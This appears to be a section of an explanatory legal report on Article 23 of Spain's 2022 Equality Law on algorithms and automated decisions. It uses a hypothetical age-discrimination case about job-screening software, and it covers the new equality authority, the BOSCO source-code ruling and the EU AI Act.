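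Spain missed the deadline to implement the directive, as did most of the EU. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four member states were late, and that unions feared some governments would use the directive to weaken existing laws. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries with the necessary legislation. Lithuania appears to have been the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

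The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission had urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". Countries that delay risk fines. The International Labour Organization also adopted a convention on platform work in 2026, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Spain still has no presumption of employment for people who clean homes or drive passengers through an app.

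## What Article 23 of the 2022 Equality Law requires and what it has changed

Less than ten months after the final version of the Rider Law, Spain's parliament passed a general anti-discrimination law, Law 15/2022 of 12 July 2022. It covers areas including employment, housing, health care and education, and prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, illness, socioeconomic situation and any other personal or social circumstance. Article 23 concerns artificial intelligence and automated decisions. Most of it applies to the state, and only one of its four paragraphs mentions companies.

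### The four paragraphs

Under Article 23(1) of *Ley 15/2022, de 12 de julio, integral para la igualdad de trato* (BOE, 2022), public administrations must "favour" the introduction of mechanisms so that the algorithms they use in decision-making take account of bias minimisation, transparency and accountability, where technically feasible. This is weaker than a duty to remove bias, since administrations need only favour mechanisms that make their algorithms consider criteria for reducing it. The scope is broad, however, and the mechanisms must cover training data, whereas labour lawyers disagree about whether the Rider Law's information duty does. The paragraph also provides for promoting impact assessments to identify discriminatory bias.

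Paragraph 2 has the firmest verb, requiring administrations to "prioritise" transparency in the design and use of decision-making algorithms, and the ability to interpret the resulting decisions. It makes no exception for technical difficulty. Suppose a regional government is choosing between two programs that rank candidates for public jobs, and one is slightly more accurate while the other shows officials why each candidate got their place. The government could hardly claim to have prioritised transparency if it never considered this difference.

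Paragraph 3 requires companies as well as public administrations to "promote" the use of artificial intelligence that is ethical, trustworthy and respectful of fundamental rights, following EU recommendations in particular. A company could probably comply by publishing a code of ethics or sending its managers on a course. The paragraph doesn't require it to test its software, explain it or tell anyone that it exists. Paragraph 4, a single sentence, provides for promoting a quality seal for algorithms but doesn't specify who should create it or by when.

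The duty to "promote" ethical software is hard to enforce because nobody could identify when a company fails to do so. Article 9 of the same law, by contrast, bars employers from asking job applicants about their health, so an applicant who is asked knows at once that the employer has broken the law.

The Rider Law's information duty, Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, is also much easier to enforce than Article 23. It gives works councils a right to information from every employer, backed by fines and court orders like the one against Foundever. Article 23 gives no particular person a right and sets no specific consequence for a breach. But it covers decisions about patients, tenants and benefit claimants, whom no works council represents.

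### A standard for courts or a statement of policy

The Rider Law expressly covered artificial intelligence systems a year before the Equality Law, so it is doubtful that Article 23 was Spain's first positive regulation of artificial intelligence, as supporters have described it. They argue more convincingly that judges can use the article as a standard. Article 7 of the Equality Law requires courts to prefer the interpretation that protects victims more effectively. Under Article 4, an employer may justify a practice that disadvantages a group only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are adequate, necessary and proportionate. A judge applying this test to a screening program could reasonably ask whether anyone had examined it for bias, and cite Article 23 as a reason to expect such an examination.

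Critics see Article 23 as a statement of policy without sanctions, which is nearly right. The law provides fines of €300 to €10,000 for "formal irregularities" that have no discriminatory effect, and a breach of Article 23 could in theory be one of these. But an official would have to show which formality the offender had neglected, and the article doesn't contain any.

The law's real demands on users of algorithms begin with Article 25, which requires sufficient methods to detect discrimination and measures to prevent and stop it. Failure to comply can lead to administrative, civil and, in some cases, criminal liability. Article 27 makes employers liable for discrimination within their organisation if they have neglected these duties. Neither article mentions algorithms, but Article 3 expressly brings artificial intelligence and large-scale data processing within the law's scope. An employer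 that had screened applicants by software for three years without comparing the results by age or sex would therefore be in a weak position, even if it had done much to promote ethical technology.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose Carmen, a 57-year-old accountant, applies for a job at an insurance company at 11 p.m. and receives a rejection four minutes later. She suspects that software screened her out because of her age.

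Article 23 gives Carmen no right she can claim, but Article 9 does. It forbids employers to exclude people from jobs because of their age, including through selection criteria. A program that deducted points for her date of birth would discriminate directly. The article also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a certain age at a particular disadvantage. A program that favoured applicants who had graduated in the past 15 years would not use Carmen's age, but would have much the same effect.

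Carmen's difficulty is proving discrimination. Article 30 shifts the burden of proof much as in the Foundever case, so the company has to justify its measures only once she has presented well-founded indications of discrimination. The four-minute reply suggests that a machine rejected her, but not that it did so because of her age. Statistics on who got interviews would help more, but only the company has them. Suppose it interviewed 60 of 300 applicants under 45 but only 4 of 100 over 50. The rates would be 20% and 4%, and at the combined rate of 16%, 16 of the older applicants would have got an interview. A gap this large would probably require the company to justify itself, perhaps by showing that the younger applicants were better qualified.

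EU data protection law may get her some of the evidence. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

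Carmen could therefore ask whether she would have passed if she had graduated in 2012 instead of 1992. This right covers only automated decisions, but the Court had already interpreted that term broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

Carmen might also get help from worker representatives. The insurer's works council can ask about the program under Article 64.4(d), which covers access to employment. However, the council has no duty to act for an outsider. If she belongs to a union, the union can sue on her behalf with her express authorisation.

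If Carmen wins, the court can order the company to stop discriminating and to compensate her. Once she has established discrimination, the law presumes moral harm, so she doesn't need to prove distress. The company must also restore her to her previous situation where possible, which probably means making her a candidate again rather than giving her the job.

The Equality Law sets fines of up to €500,000, but Article 46 leaves employment cases to the older statute on labour offences, under which discrimination in hiring is a very serious offence with fines from €7,501 to €225,018. The shift in the burden of proof does not apply in penalty proceedings, so the Labour Inspectorate would have to prove the discrimination. Carmen could therefore win compensation with evidence too weak to support a fine.

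### The equality authority

The law also created the Independent Authority for Equal Treatment and Non-Discrimination, which could do some of this work for her. It offers free advice and can investigate especially serious or important cases. Companies must then supply the information it requests, normally within ten days. The authority can bring court cases and ask the government to impose penalties, but it may not mediate in labour disputes. Parliament amended civil court procedure so that the authority could sue for victims who authorise it. It did not make the same change for the labour courts, where Carmen's claim would belong, so the authority's role there is less certain.

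The rejection of one accountant's job application may not be serious enough for the authority to investigate. A program used by hundreds of employers would be a stronger case for investigation. The authority could compare the program's results across companies, which neither an applicant nor a single works council can do.

The authority started very late. The law gave the government six months, until January 2023, to approve the authority's statute. In a report on the situation up to March 2025, ECRI, the Council of Europe's commission against racism, still described the authority as a body envisaged by the law. The government made provisional arrangements in May 2025 and approved the statute in July 2026, three and a half years after the deadline.

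BOE's *Real Decreto 606/2026, de 22 de julio* (2026) bars the authority from taking instructions from the government, but the Equality Ministry funds it until it has its own budget. The ministry also provides administrative support until a start date that the minister must set by order. The Fundación Secretariado Gitano's *Statute governing the Independent Authority for Equal Treatment and Non-Discrimination approved* (2026) welcomed the decree as essential to making anti-discrimination law effective. Other organisations also welcomed it but asked for "sufficient resources", according to Europa Press' *ONG aplauden la activación de la Autoridad Independiente* (2026). Funding matters particularly for a case like Carmen's, because examining a screening program takes technical staff.

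The authority, which calls itself AINODI, is now at least partly operating. By September 2026 it had a website with a complaints page, a telephone line and an advice service. According to BOE sin paja's *Fiscalía y Autoridad Antidiscriminación firman un convenio* (2026), it signed an agreement with the public prosecutors in November providing for a protocol on referring cases, specialised training and the exchange of case law. It must also agree with the Institute of Women, the body responsible for sex discrimination, on how to handle cases that involve several grounds of discrimination. Carmen's case would fall into this group if she suspected that the software disfavoured older women in particular.

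The law requires a four-year national strategy. Baena (2026), in *El Gobierno aprueba una Estrategia estatal para la igualdad de trato*, reported its approval on 26 November 2026, more than four years after the law took effect.

### How courts have used Article 23

Labour courts quickly began applying other parts of the Equality Law, above all in cases of employees dismissed while ill, but they seem to have made little use of Article 23. De la Iglesia Aza searched for rulings on algorithmic transparency and found very few. Her search would probably have picked up any judgment that quoted the article, but it did not cover administrative penalties, and some later judgment might mention the article in passing. Still, no prominent ruling or penalty appears to rest on it. An official quality seal does not appear to have come into general use either. The government had already planned one in its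 2020 artificial intelligence strategy, before the law was passed.

The best-known Spanish ruling on algorithmic transparency concerns the kind of public software that Article 23 covers. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting eligible people. In 2018 it asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specifications, test results and source code. The national transparency council granted access to the technical documents but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

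On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. The state had argued that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and expose the system to attack. The Court weighed these concerns against the public's interest in checking a program that determines who receives a social benefit, and found that the concerns did not justify keeping the code secret. Human Rights Watch noted in *World Report 2026; Spain* that the ruling followed legal challenges by transparency campaigners.

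Civio requested the code four years before Article 23 existed and won without it, under the 2013 transparency law and the constitutional right of access to public records. The 2013 law gives the public access to information held by the state, so Carmen could not use it to obtain an insurance company's code. She might be able to use it if she had applied for a job with a public body.

### The EU's rules and Spain's supervisory agency

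The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act turns several of Article 23's aims into duties. Its high-risk category includes software that employers use to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks, or monitor workers. When the postponed rules for these systems take effect in December 2027, suppliers will have to examine training data for bias, document how the system works and make human supervision possible. Employers will have to appoint competent supervisors, keep the system's logs, inform workers and their representatives before using it, and tell applicants such as Carmen that they are using it. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes.

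Spain set up an agency for supervising artificial intelligence, AESIA, in A Coruña. Its functions include supervising systems that may pose significant risks to equal treatment, particularly between women and men (BOE, 2026). AESIA could therefore examine the screening program, while the Labour Inspectorate and the equality authority dealt with how the employer treated applicants.

The Act leaves each country to set its own rules on penalties, and Sánchez's government proposed a law on the governance of artificial intelligence. Congress sent the bill to committee and set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for amendments, according to BOCG's *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). AEDAF, an association of tax advisers, objected that the bill imposed demanding compliance rules and penalties on companies while protecting public administrations, especially the tax authorities,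 from scrutiny. If AEDAF is right, the bill's priorities would be the opposite of those in Article 23, which places most of its demands on the state.

A general election then interrupted the bill's progress. Cabrera (2026) reported in *Sánchez pierde la presidencia del Gobierno tras caer el PSOE* that Sánchez had lost the election of 29 November, with his Socialist party down to 115 seats. He resigned as party leader but remains acting prime minister, according to RTVE's *¿Qué competencias tiene el Gobierno en funciones?* (2026). Bills that parliament has not passed generally lapse when it dissolves for an election, and an acting government may not present new ones, including a national budget. The equality authority will therefore probably have to wait for the next government to get its own funding.
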